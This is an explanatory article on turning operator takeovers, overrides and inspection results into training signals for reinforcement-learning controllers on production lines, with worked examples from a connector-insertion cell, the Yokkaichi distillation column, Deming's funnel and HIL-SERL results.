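# Turning operator corrections into reward signals for reinforcement learning in manufacturing

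## Reinforcement learning on a production line

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, each result receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total score over time. Bad tries do little harm in a game or a simulator, but on a production line they can ruin a part or break a tool. Operators often intervene by taking hold of the robot's controls or changing a setpoint, or they scrap the part afterwards. Each of these acts is a correction that gives some information about what the controller should have done. Engineers can turn that information into a training signal in several ways, but it can also mislead them.

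### The basic terms, in one robot cell

A robot cell that pushes electrical connectors into housings might make 1,000 attempts per shift. If each attempt lasts 10 seconds and the controller picks a new motion 10 times a second, it makes 100 decisions per attempt and 100,000 per shift.

At every step the controller receives a state, *s*, which consists of the camera image, the position of the gripper and the forces at the wrist. It then outputs an action, *a*, such as moving the gripper down half a millimetre and tilting it slightly. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. After each action the controller receives a reward, *r*. The simplest choice here is 1 at the step where the connector clicks into place and 0 at every other step.

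Training does not try to make the next reward large. It tries to make the return large, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor gamma per step:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Smart Manufacturing* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) justifies discounting on the usual grounds that more distant rewards are less certain. In the connector cell, discounting also encourages the policy to finish sooner, although nobody wrote a reward term for speed. With gamma at 0.99, seating the connector on the last of the 100 steps gives the first step a return of about 0.37, while seating it on step 50 gives about 0.61. With gamma at 0.9, the first figure drops to about 0.00003, so the start of the attempt gets practically no signal. An engineer who doubles the control rate also has to revisit gamma, because an attempt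 of the same length then takes twice as many steps.

A single reward of 1 at the end of 100 steps is not much to learn from, so training adds a second network, the critic. The critic, Q(*s*,*a*), estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. It learns by comparing neighbouring steps. Suppose its estimate for a certain tilt is 0.60. The robot tries the tilt, receives a reward of 0, and lands in a state where the critic's estimate for the policy's next action is 0.80. The better estimate for the tilt is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, and training moves the old estimate towards it. Over many steps, this passes the value of a seated connector back to the motions that led there. The policy, in turn, shifts towards actions with high estimates. Li and colleagues describe this pairing of policy and critic, known as actor-critic, as the most used type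 of algorithm in their field.

The cell stores each step in a replay buffer as a record of state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so one attempt can contribute to many updates. If an operator steers the gripper for two seconds, the 20 resulting records still show what those motions do in those states, so the critic can use them. Learning from actions that the current policy did not choose is called off-policy learning. On-policy algorithms estimate improvements from the current policy's own choices, so they would have to discard or reweight the operator's 20 steps. This is the main reason methods for learning from takeovers tend to be off-policy. However, the critic in these methods has to extrapolate for actions that nobody has tried, and it can badly overestimate their value.

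### Why plants want corrections at all

If the reward were easy to write and trying things out were cheap, nobody would need the operator. Neither holds for most contact work.

A reward of 1 for a seated connector doesn't account for a scraped contact, a cracked latch or a housing that will fail in six months. An experienced assembler can feel the difference between a clean click and a bad one, but that feel is hard to turn into a formula over force readings. The finish of a polished surface is similarly hard to define. An engineer can add a penalty for excessive force, but its size is hard to set. If the penalty is 0.5, then ignoring discounting, a policy that rams the connector home gets 0.5 and one that gives up gets 0, so the policy learns to ram. If the penalty is 2, a policy does better by never touching the housing early in training, when more than half of the attempts may break the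 limit. Process control has the same problem. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major challenge that practitioners mostly handle with penalty terms, which let a policy break a limit when the gain exceeds the penalty. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes human input as particularly useful for tasks whose reward is hard or impossible to define.

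Exploration is another problem, because a policy can only find a better motion by trying motions it is unsure of, and here it tries them with a stiff arm and a real part in the gripper. If 5% of attempts end in damage, the cell scraps 50 housings a shift. Worse, until the first connector goes in, every attempt scores 0, however close it comes. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smart control, real impact* that conventional algorithms need too many trials for a live plant, where each trial brings risk and cost. They work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, which sell an alternative, but the point holds regardless. An operator helps with both problems by stopping attempts that are about to break something and by guiding a few connectors into place on the first day, so that the buffer holds some successes.

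Companies have begun to sell this as a product. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'* describes a firm founded by former leaders of Google DeepMind's Applied Robotics team. Workers can show the firm's robots a task and correct them on the spot, and customers use the robots to tend 3D printers and take apart hard drives. The article is based on a company media release and includes no success rates.

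### What operators do, and how much an engineer can read from it

*Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts people by role. The operator demonstrates a task or adjusts parameters, the collaborator works alongside the robot, and the supervisor monitors and scores the robot. On a real line, one person may do all of this within an hour, so sorting by action is more useful for building a training pipeline.

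The most informative act is the takeover, in which the operator steers the robot directly for some steps. Two seconds of steering yield 20 pairs of a state and the action the operator chose there, but they don't show why the operator took over. The operator may have seen a jam coming, disliked a noise, or been impatient. Things probably began to go wrong before the takeover, since people need time to notice and react. The 80 steps that the operator left alone can't be treated as approvals, because the operator may not have been watching.

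In an override, the operator replaces a setpoint or a decision, for example by lowering the cell's force limit from 40 to 30 newtons. The engineer learns the direction and size of the correction, but not whether the new value suits this batch of housings, this afternoon's temperature or every connector from now on. Overrides are routine in chemical plants, where experienced operators halt automatic control and change values by hand when rain suddenly shifts the air temperature (Yokogawa, 2022).

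An emergency stop provides much less information than a corrected action. Somebody judged that the motion had to end at once but didn't indicate a better action. The cause may also have been unrelated to the policy, such as a hand inside the fence.

Inspection, by contrast, judges the product itself, which is what matters to the manufacturer. But a rejection comes late, and its single label covers all 100 steps of the attempt. If inspection happens an hour downstream, the line will have made another 125 connectors by then, possibly with the same fault.

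A change to the job order is easy to overlook, such as when a shift lead moves an urgent batch ahead of the one the scheduler picked. For a scheduling policy, this is an override. It shows that the shift lead ranked one job above another, but not whether the reason was a due date, a missing tray or a colleague off sick. For the insertion policy, the change only affects which connectors arrive and gives no feedback on how well it inserts them.

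### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned policy took over adjustments that operators had been making by hand to a distillation column. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022 and has belonged to ENEOS Materials since. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the control-systems maker Yokogawa sponsored, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred times a day. They were trying to hold the liquid level steady while drawing as much heat as possible from waste heat instead of fresh steam. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its existing control system and with advanced process control, a model-based layer that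 feeds setpoints to simpler feedback loops. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, adds in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the results of the manual adjustments varied with the operator's expertise.

The replacement was a policy that sets both valves itself. Yokogawa trained it on a simulator of the plant using FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Hasegawa, training took about 30 learning trials. The two companies then checked the policy against past and live data, and their checklist included whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After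 that, the policy set the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

Yokogawa's releases and the trade accounts give the system's aims (a steady level, product within specification, maximum use of waste heat) but not its reward formula or who wrote it. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and credits the stable operation to the process-control knowledge built into it. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant explains that FKDPP in general gets its "punishment" from boundaries that engineers code around the control parameters. Since JSR set the problem and Yokogawa built the AI system, we can infer that engineers most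 likely wrote the reward by hand from the plant's stated goals.

From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the policy reportedly ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any off-spec product. Yokogawa reports that steam use and CO2 emissions fell by 40% over about a year in which outside temperatures varied by some 40ºC. The baseline is the steam that the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so this is a before-and-after comparison from the vendor and its customer, without absolute quantities. Control Global reports that the system has been in routine use for more than four years, which is stronger evidence that it works than the percentage reduction.

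None of these accounts describes the operators' corrections as training data, and Yokogawa even lists needing no labelled data among the algorithm's advantages. Every recommendation that an operator declined during the six months of review was a correction, but the companies do not report logging the refusals or feeding them to the algorithm. Staff knowledge did reach the policy more slowly, through further training. Engineers returned to training when the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, and they used data analyses from ENEOS Materials for a revised version in April 2022. On the published evidence, reinforcement learning at Yokkaichi made corrections unnecessary without learning from them.

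Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators phoned a plant manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A log of takeovers for that period would be empty, so anyone learning from it would miss these doubts. By the plant's account, the policy's unfamiliar moves were sound.

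### Three routes from a correction to a training signal

Suppose the policy in the connector cell tilts a connector, which starts to jam. The operator takes over at step 61 and steers for 20 steps, until the connector seats at step 80. An engineer can use this episode in three different ways.

The 20 records can go into the replay buffer as data, with the operator's actions in them and a reward of 1 on the last record because the connector went in. HIL-SERL, a system for training robots on real hardware, works similarly. Because the reward is still task success, the policy can become faster than the operator, provided that success is detected reliably.

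Alternatively, the intervention itself can supply the reward. The engineer assigns a reward of −1 to step 60, the last step before the operator intervened, and 0 to every other step. The policy then learns to avoid situations that lead operators to intervene. RLIF works this way. It needs neither a success detector nor skilled corrections, but it depends entirely on when operators choose to intervene.

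The remaining route, reward inference, treats the correction as evidence of what the operator prefers. The operator levelled the connector when the policy would have kept pushing, so the engineer looks for a reward that scores levelling higher than pushing, then trains on that reward. The inferred reward also applies to attempts that nobody corrected. But many rewards fit the same 20 steps. The operator may have objected to the tilt, the sideways force or the scraping sound, and because all three stopped in this attempt, the correction doesn't show which one mattered.

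## Recording corrections and sorting the needed from the needless

All three routes start from a stored record, and any data the cell does not store at the time is lost. The table shows an example record for the jammed connector, with invented but plausible values.

| Field | Entry for this takeover | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 on the robot's clock, steps 61 to 80 of attempt 412 | Images and forces don't line up with the takeover. Half a second of error shifts the blame by five steps. |
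| Policy version | 14 | The engineer trains against faults that a later version no longer has. |
| Sensor state before | Images, gripper position and wrist forces for steps 11 to 60. Sideways force climbs from 4 to 19 newtons after step 45. | The data show the jam but not the tilt that led to it. |
| Action proposed | Down 0.5 mm, same tilt (first of 20 steps) | Nobody can tell how far the operator disagreed with the policy, or whether they disagreed at all. |
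| Action executed | Up 0.2 mm, tilt back 1.5° (first of 20 steps) | The critic credits the seated connector to motions that the robot never made. |
| Operator or shift | Operator 7, late shift | One person's habit looks like a property of the process. |
| Reason | Danger | A takeover for a missing tray counts against the policy. |
| Material lot | Housings, lot 2291 | A lot of tight housings looks like a worse policy. |
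| Tool wear | 18,400 insertions on these gripper pads | The policy learns to compensate for worn pads and keeps doing so after a pad change. |
| Later quality result | Passed the electrical test at 15:35, one contact scraped | A rescue that damaged the part becomes an example to copy. |

The policy has to keep computing its own action while the operator steers. Otherwise the "action proposed" field is blank for the 20 steps where it is most useful. The cell should also record attempts in which nobody intervened, filling in every field except the reason, because without them an engineer can't know whether 19 newtons is unusual. For an override, the two action fields hold the old and new setpoints. The refused recommendations at Yokkaichi would have fitted the same form.

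### How far back, and under whose name

Five seconds of history is a guess about how long a problem takes to show. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. They then used a separately trained critic to compare the steps where people intervened with the steps where they didn't. The quality of the policy's current action hardly differed, but progress over the preceding steps did. People tended to step in after the critic's estimate had levelled off or fallen for a while. A record that holds only the last frame therefore omits what the person was reacting to. Eight people in a simulator is a small sample, and an operator who watches four cells at once may behave differently.

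A five-second window would be too short for a slow process. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes an exercise in air separation in which a program deliberately made wrong decisions during load changes and two operators had to take control from it. The fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decision, because the plant took that long to show the effect. Where the window ends also matters. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained a shared policy on up to 96 robots, used up to three seconds of context before each failure. It cut off that context a third of a second before the recorded end, since the last frames may show what happened after the task had failed. Robots in that fleet could also run different policy versions at the same time, so a date alone would not identify the version.

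The operator code matters when an engineer decides that one person's corrections were bad and wants to remove them. Deleting that person's records and retraining may not be enough, because the other operators were correcting a robot that this person had helped to train. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) compared simulated deployments with and without one user, holding the random numbers fixed. The remaining users made about as many corrections either way, but for somewhat different reasons and in different places. These differences were small, and the difference in place disappeared when users did not alternate. On a line where shifts alternate every day, the log should therefore preserve the order of corrections and policy updates as well as who made each correction. A number is enough to identify the operator, so the training pipeline never needs a name.

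### Reason codes

Six codes are few enough for an operator to choose from on a touch panel just after the event:

- Danger: a part, a tool or a person was about to come to harm. Use it for training, unless the hazard had nothing to do with the policy.
- Quality: the connector would have seated crookedly or with a scrape. Use it for training if it passes the filter described below.
- Speed: the policy was working, but too slowly. Use it only if the plant wants a shorter cycle, and check the quality results first, since an operator in a hurry may trade scrapes for seconds.
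- Upstream fault: bent pins, a missing tray, a sticking valve. Send it to maintenance.
- Test: the operator wanted to see what would happen. Keep it out of training.
- Habit: the operator does this regardless of the state of the process. Keep it out of training, and ask the operator where the habit came from.

Sending faults to maintenance protects the policy as well as the machine. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists poor tuning, sticking valves and noisy signals among the usual causes of frequent intervention. Operators often nudge a sticking valve repeatedly until it moves. A policy trained on those nudges learns to make them too, and once the valve is repaired, they disturb the process.

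"Test" is easy to overlook because it can look like a firm opinion. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who ignores an alert to replace a pump because she has a spare ready and wants to learn whether the prediction is accurate. A log without reasons would show the same entry if she had judged the alert to be wrong.

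Few operators will choose "habit" as the reason for a correction, so the engineer usually has to assign that code afterwards. For example, the engineer might find that operator 7 lowers the force limit to 30 newtons at the start of every late shift, whichever housings are on the line. It also helps to make "no reason given" the default, because a busy operator who has to pick a reason will pick whichever button is nearest.

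### How often operators override, and why

The available figures come from process plants, where an operator can switch a simple feedback controller from automatic to manual. Nash (2020), the president of Control Station, which sells software for monitoring such controllers, reports that across 116 plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their intended mode and another 5% were occasionally outside it. The figure usually quoted before that was more than 30%, from a 1993 article by the head of another company in the business. The difference may be progress, as Nash says, but the older figure was an impression from projects, and the newer one comes from plants that had bought monitoring software. Neither figure counts corrections, and a controller left in manual for a month may involve one correction or thousands. Control Station has a more useful measure, the total number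 of mode switches, setpoint changes in automatic and output changes in manual.

Nash writes that operators take over critical or dangerous loops when these run close to a limit, and when production rates change but nobody has reconfigured the controller. They also report feeling safer when they are in control. A policy could learn something from the first two situations. The feeling of safety is harder to use because it may come from long experience with a bad controller or have no particular cause. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* sides with the operators and advises engineers to look for faults first in the loops that stay in manual.

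An override can carry little information when overriding is routine, as it is with drug safety alerts in medicine. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for these alerts and lists workload and repeated exposure among the known causes of alert fatigue. If a clinician dismisses nine alerts in ten, we can learn almost nothing about a patient from any one dismissal.

An engineer can't assume that a correction was needed just because somebody made it. In the robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people supplied about 40,000 of the 200,000 steps, and their corrections were on average worse than the study's demonstrations. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that, on physical robots, frequent guidance in uncertain states often worked less well than letting the robot explore within safety limits.

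### Deming's funnel

An operator can act carefully on a correct measurement and still make the product worse. Suppose a camera measures how far each seated connector sits to the left or right of its target. The process isn't drifting, but the offset varies from part to part, with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, because housings and grips differ slightly. One connector lands 0.12 mm to the right, so the operator moves the robot's sideways setting 0.12 mm to the left.

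W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality, used a funnel to show why correcting after every miss is a mistake. Control Global's *Methods to assess whether a change warrants correction via controls*, a column by the engineer Russ Rhinehart, describes the demonstration. Marbles dropped through a funnel onto a target scatter around it. If the person dropping them moves the funnel after every marble to make up for the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely.

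Call *e*(*t*) the deviation that part *t* would have had at the original setting, with variance *s*², independent from part to part. Call *x*(*t*) the operator's total adjustment so far. The camera sees *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*). The operator cancels what the camera saw, so the new adjustment is

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - y(t) = -e(t)$$

and the next part lands at

$$y(t+1) = e(t+1) - e(t).$$

The two terms are independent, so their variances add up to 2*s*². The standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, or 41%, from 0.10 mm to 0.141 mm. If the tolerance is ±0.30 mm and the deviations follow a normal distribution, about 3 connectors in 1,000 are out of tolerance without the operator's corrections and about 34 with them.

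The operator will probably not notice that a correction was needless. After an unusually large deviation, the next part tends to land closer to the target even without a correction, so the correction seems to have worked.

A policy trained to copy these overrides learns to move the setting by minus the last deviation. It then does this for every part on every shift, which is more often than the operator did. Random mistakes would average out over a large dataset, but these always move the setting in the opposite direction to the last deviation, so collecting more overrides only makes the policy copy them more exactly.

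*The Funnel Experiment* also lists two even worse rules from Deming's demonstration. In one, the operator measures the correction from the original setting and forgets the adjustment already in place. In the other, the operator sets up the robot to match the last connector, as when each new worker learns the job from the previous one. In both cases, every part adds another *s*² to the variance, so after 100 parts the standard deviation is ten times the original.

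### When the process drifts

The argument depends on the deviations being independent, and many real ones aren't. Gripper pads wear, rooms warm up, and a new lot of material differs from the last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control can increase variance but argues that the conditions for this seldom occur in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades.

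A random walk is the opposite extreme from the funnel. Between one part and the next, the true offset moves by a random step with variance *q*², and there is no other noise. If nobody adjusts the setting, the variance grows to *nq*² after *n* parts. Cancelling each deviation in full, which did harm in the funnel, is the right response here because it leaves only the newest step, with variance *q*².

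A connector cell will usually have both noise and drift. Let the operator cancel a fraction *G* of each deviation, let *d*(*t*) be the true offset that remains, and let *w*(*t*+1) be the next step of the drift. Then

$$d(t+1) = (1-G)\,d(t) - G\,e(t) + w(t+1).$$

For any *G* between 0 and 2, the variance of *d* settles at (*G*²*s*² + *q*²)/(*G*(2 − *G*)). Adding the next part's own noise gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{2Gs^2 + q^2}{G(2-G)}.$$

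This is smallest when *G*²/(1 − *G*) = *q*²/*s*². If each drift step has a twentieth of the variance of the noise, the best *G* is 0.2. For the cell, the standard deviations are then:

| Share of each deviation the operator cancels | Noise only | Noise and drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 mm | 0.245 mm at the 100th part, and growing |
| One fifth | 0.105 mm | 0.112 mm |
| One half | 0.115 mm | 0.118 mm |
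| All | 0.141 mm | 0.143 mm |

With this much drift, leaving the cell alone becomes worse than even full cancellation after 21 parts, or about three and a half minutes of production. If there was no drift, cancelling a fifth is only 5% worse than leaving the cell alone. The exact fraction matters less than one might expect. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013), a consultant's summary of work by George Box and Alberto Luceño, treats pure noise and the pure random walk as the two extremes of a single model and repeats their suggestion of 0.2 as a reasonable default. In its own simulation, the best value was 0.5, and 0.2 did nearly as well.

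The bottom row of the table shows that when corrections fully cancel the drift, the measured parts look almost the same as if the process had not drifted. An engineer analysing the logs therefore has to work out what would have happened without the corrections.

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) estimated what would have happened without operators' corrections at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. Operators adjusted the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity at 100 units. For each batch, the engineers calculated how much the viscosity had shifted because the logged catalyst amount differed from the nominal 50 gallons, then subtracted that shift. Over 106 batches, the typical (root mean square) deviation from the target would have been 6.00 units with no adjustment. Skilled operators achieved 4.15, and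 a simple rule that made a partial adjustment after each batch would have achieved an estimated 2.96. After the plant installed that rule, the deviation over 213 later batches was 3.48, compared with the 8.62 expected without adjustment.

An engineer who dismissed these operators' corrections as tampering would have lost a 30% improvement, but a policy that copied them perfectly would have stayed at 4.15. The calculation requires a record of the executed action and an estimate of how strongly the adjustment acts. The plant's rule of thumb was that a gallon of catalyst had an effect of 0.75 units, while Vander Wiel and colleagues used 1.5. An operator who relied on the rule of thumb to cancel a deviation would have added twice the catalyst required.

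Small adjustments also have costs, such as downtime. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, recount Box and Jenkins's result that if each adjustment has a fixed cost, the best policy under this kind of drift is a dead band. The operator makes no change until the process is forecast to move outside a band around the target, then adjusts the setting to cancel the forecast deviation. Something like a dead band is best even when adjustments are free but imprecise, as manual adjustments often are.

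### A rule for sorting

Rhinehart proposes a filter that watches a controller's output and blocks any change without statistical evidence behind it. An engineer can apply the same idea to operators' overrides:

1. Sort by reason code. Danger caused by the policy goes to training without a statistical test. Upstream faults go to maintenance, and tests and known habits go to a separate store. Quality, speed and blank codes continue.
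2. Subtract the operators' adjustments from the last 100 deviations and test the result for drift. Take the average squared difference between neighbouring parts and divide it by the variance of all 100. Pure noise gives about 2, and the drifting cell above about 1.1. A value under 1.67 counts as drift, and pure noise falls below that about one time in twenty.
3. If there is no drift, use control-chart limits. Keep the override only if the deviation that prompted it lay more than three standard deviations from the average.
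4. If there is drift, forecast the next deviation as 0.2 times the latest one plus 0.8 times the previous forecast, again with the adjustments subtracted. Keep the override if it moves the setting towards cancelling the forecast. If it goes further than that, trim the stored action to the forecast.

Takeovers happen within one attempt, so there is no series of parts to test. The engineer can instead compare the seconds before the takeover with the same stage of successful attempts without a takeover. If sideways force at that stage averages 6 newtons with a standard deviation of 3, a limit three standard deviations above the average is 15 newtons. The takeover at 19 newtons would have counted as needed even under the code "quality".

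This rule will discard some of the best corrections. An experienced operator who hears a scrape or sees a new lot arriving acts before any deviation appears, so the rule classes the correction as tampering. It would also reject the corrections operators make when rain cools a chemical plant, if they acted early enough. It drops corrections for anything the cell doesn't measure, such as surface finish. It is also slow to detect small, lasting shifts. If the offset jumps by one standard deviation, it takes 44 parts on average before one falls outside the limits, and until then the drift test may miss the jump as well. A cumulative sum chart, which Rhinehart prefers and the General Electric plant used, detects such shifts sooner because it adds up small deviations in the same direction.

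For these reasons, the engineer should store rejected corrections rather than delete them, and have an experienced operator review a sample every week. If one person's rejected corrections repeatedly come just before a process shift that the control chart later confirms, that person is probably noticing something the sensors don't detect. The engineer should then find out what it is and measure it.

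## Training on corrected actions, with task success as the reward

The most direct way to use a cell's stored corrections is as training data. HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) is the most developed system of this kind. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train real robots to insert memory cards, fit part of a car dashboard and thread a timing belt, among other tasks.

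### How HIL-SERL trains a policy

The engineer first chooses the cameras, crops their images to the area where the parts meet, and trains a success classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. An operator then steers the robot through 20 to 30 successful attempts with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. These demonstrations go into one replay buffer, and a second, initially empty, stores experience gathered during training.

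The policy now drives the robot while the operator watches. During a takeover, the operator's action completely replaces the policy's. HIL-SERL stores takeover steps in both buffers and the policy's own steps only in the second. Meanwhile, a separate process draws training batches, half from each buffer, and regularly sends an updated policy to the robot. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

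Storing takeover steps twice gives them much more weight in training. Suppose the connector cell starts with 25 demonstrations of 100 steps each and then makes 200 attempts of the same length, with the operator steering 10% of the time. The first buffer then holds 4,500 steps and the second 20,000. Takeover steps make up 10% of the steps in the attempts but about 27% of an average batch, and each is drawn about 5.4 times as often as one of the policy's own steps.

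Each update reduces two losses. The critic's loss is

$$L_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - (r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a')])\big)^2\Big].$$

Here φ stands for the critic's weights and θ for the policy's. The loss is the squared gap between the critic's estimate for a stored step and its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The bar over φ marks a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, so the target doesn't shift with every update. For a takeover step, *a* is the operator's action, but *a*′ is always an action the current policy would choose in the next state *s*′. The critic therefore estimates the value of taking the operator's action and then following the policy.

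The policy's loss, usually called the actor loss, is

$$L_\pi(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q_\phi(s,a)] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s))\Big].$$

The first term moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. The second contains the entropy, H, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. This term keeps the policy from settling on the first motion that works, and training adjusts its weight α automatically. The operator's action influences the policy only through what the critic has learned about its results, because the action doesn't appear in this loss.

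### Copying a rescue or learning from its result

Imitation learning instead uses the same records as examples to copy. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the operator's action in each recorded state. Small errors then carry the robot into states that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by running the learned policy, collecting an expert's actions for the states it reaches, and retraining on the enlarged dataset. In HG-DAgger, a 2018 variant, the expert takes over only when the policy is doing badly. Both methods cover the states the policy reaches better than behaviour cloning does, but the policy still learns to copy the expert, including any bad habits.

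Sirius, a 2022 system from the University of Texas at Austin, also learns by imitation, but it gives more weight to steps recorded during a takeover and less to the steps just before one, assuming that the operator stepped in because those earlier steps were going wrong. This reduces the influence of the policy's mistakes but not the operator's.

Suppose the operator's rescue in attempt 412, where the connector jammed and the operator took over at step 61, was clumsy. The operator backed the connector out further than necessary, paused to look, levelled it, and only then corrected its sideways position. The connector was level above the socket at step 75 and clicked in at step 80. With HG-DAgger, the policy learns the whole detour, including the pause. It may even pause for longer than the operator did, because the state hardly changes while the robot holds still, so the policy can keep choosing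 to hold still.

With HIL-SERL, the click earns a reward of 1, and the critic passes that value back to earlier steps. With gamma at 0.99, the position at step 75 is worth about 0.95 once the policy can finish from there, and the operator's detour from step 61 is worth about 0.83. On a later attempt the connector jams in the same way, but the policy happens to level it and shift it sideways at once, reaching the good position in 6 steps instead of 14. That route is worth about 0.90, so training favours it over the operator's. The operator's clumsy rescue was still useful because it took the robot to a position close to success that it might not have found by chance for hours.

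The scraped contact in attempt 412 doesn't lower this reward, though, so a faster motion that also scraped would have scored higher still.

### Long takeovers that end in success

Luo and colleagues warn against persistently giving long takeovers that end in success, because the critic then overestimates values, particularly early in training, and learning can become unstable. The critic's loss suggests how this happens. The target for step 60 includes the value of the policy's own next action at step 61. Without the takeover, the policy would have kept pushing, which was probably worth close to 0. Because the operator stepped in, the buffers contain no record of what pushing leads to in that state. They contain only the operator's action there, worth about 0.83, and a critic with little data is likely to give the untried push a similar value. It then passes a value of about 0.82 back to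 the motion that caused the jam.

If the operator steers all the way to the socket in every attempt, this happens in dozens of states, and the double storage adds to the effect. The policy's own failures would correct the critic's estimates, but the operator keeps preventing those failures. It's better for the operator to level the connector for five steps and then let go, so that the critic learns from the policy's own result, whether it seats the connector or jams it again.

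Some long takeovers are hard to avoid. Luo and colleagues used them while their policies were immature and shortened them later. An engineer can check whether the critic's estimates are inflated by comparing its estimate at the start of an attempt with the discounted reward the policy earns without help. If the estimates average 0.6 and unassisted attempts earn 0.2, the operator is probably finishing too many attempts.

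### The results from 2024

The table shows 7 of the 12 tasks Luo and colleagues tested, with 100 trials each, and the average over all 12.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Cycle time, imitation | Cycle time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card (RAM) insertion | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
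| USB connector, grasp and insert | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Object handover | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Average of all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. The imitation average combines results from two methods. Ten tasks used HG-DAgger as the baseline, with as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of interventions. The other two, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, used plain behaviour cloning because takeovers are impractical. Without those two tasks the imitation average is 54.2%, which doesn't change the comparison much.

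Luo and colleagues tried training their system without operator corrections on three tasks, and found that corrections made a large difference on two. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system's success rate was 48% on memory card insertion and 0% on the dashboard task. With corrections and only 20 demonstrations, it reached 100% on both. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping the object. Without demonstrations or corrections, the system failed on all three tasks.

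I wouldn't plan a production line around the 100% figure, though. A hundred successes in a hundred trials can't rule out a true rate of 97%, which would mean 30 failures per shift in the connector cell. These were also laboratory tasks without extensive variation, and in many of them the robot already held the part. Two other groups have since run HIL-SERL as a baseline and got lower success rates. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) reports 88% on memory card insertion, averaged over five training runs, and *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 65% on industrial connectors after three hours. Both groups were presenting their own systems and used set-ups that differed from the original, but a plant's set-up will differ too.

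### Connector insertion on industrial parts

An earlier study comes closer to production-line volumes. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Luo, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained robots at Google X and DeepMind to insert three types of connector. They kept all experience in a single buffer, sampled it uniformly, and treated the operator's actions as the robot's own. The operator typically stepped in when a plug had slipped down beside its socket. The reward there is 0 in every direction, so the policy could not learn to lift the plug out, and the operator did it instead. About ten such corrections per task were enough.

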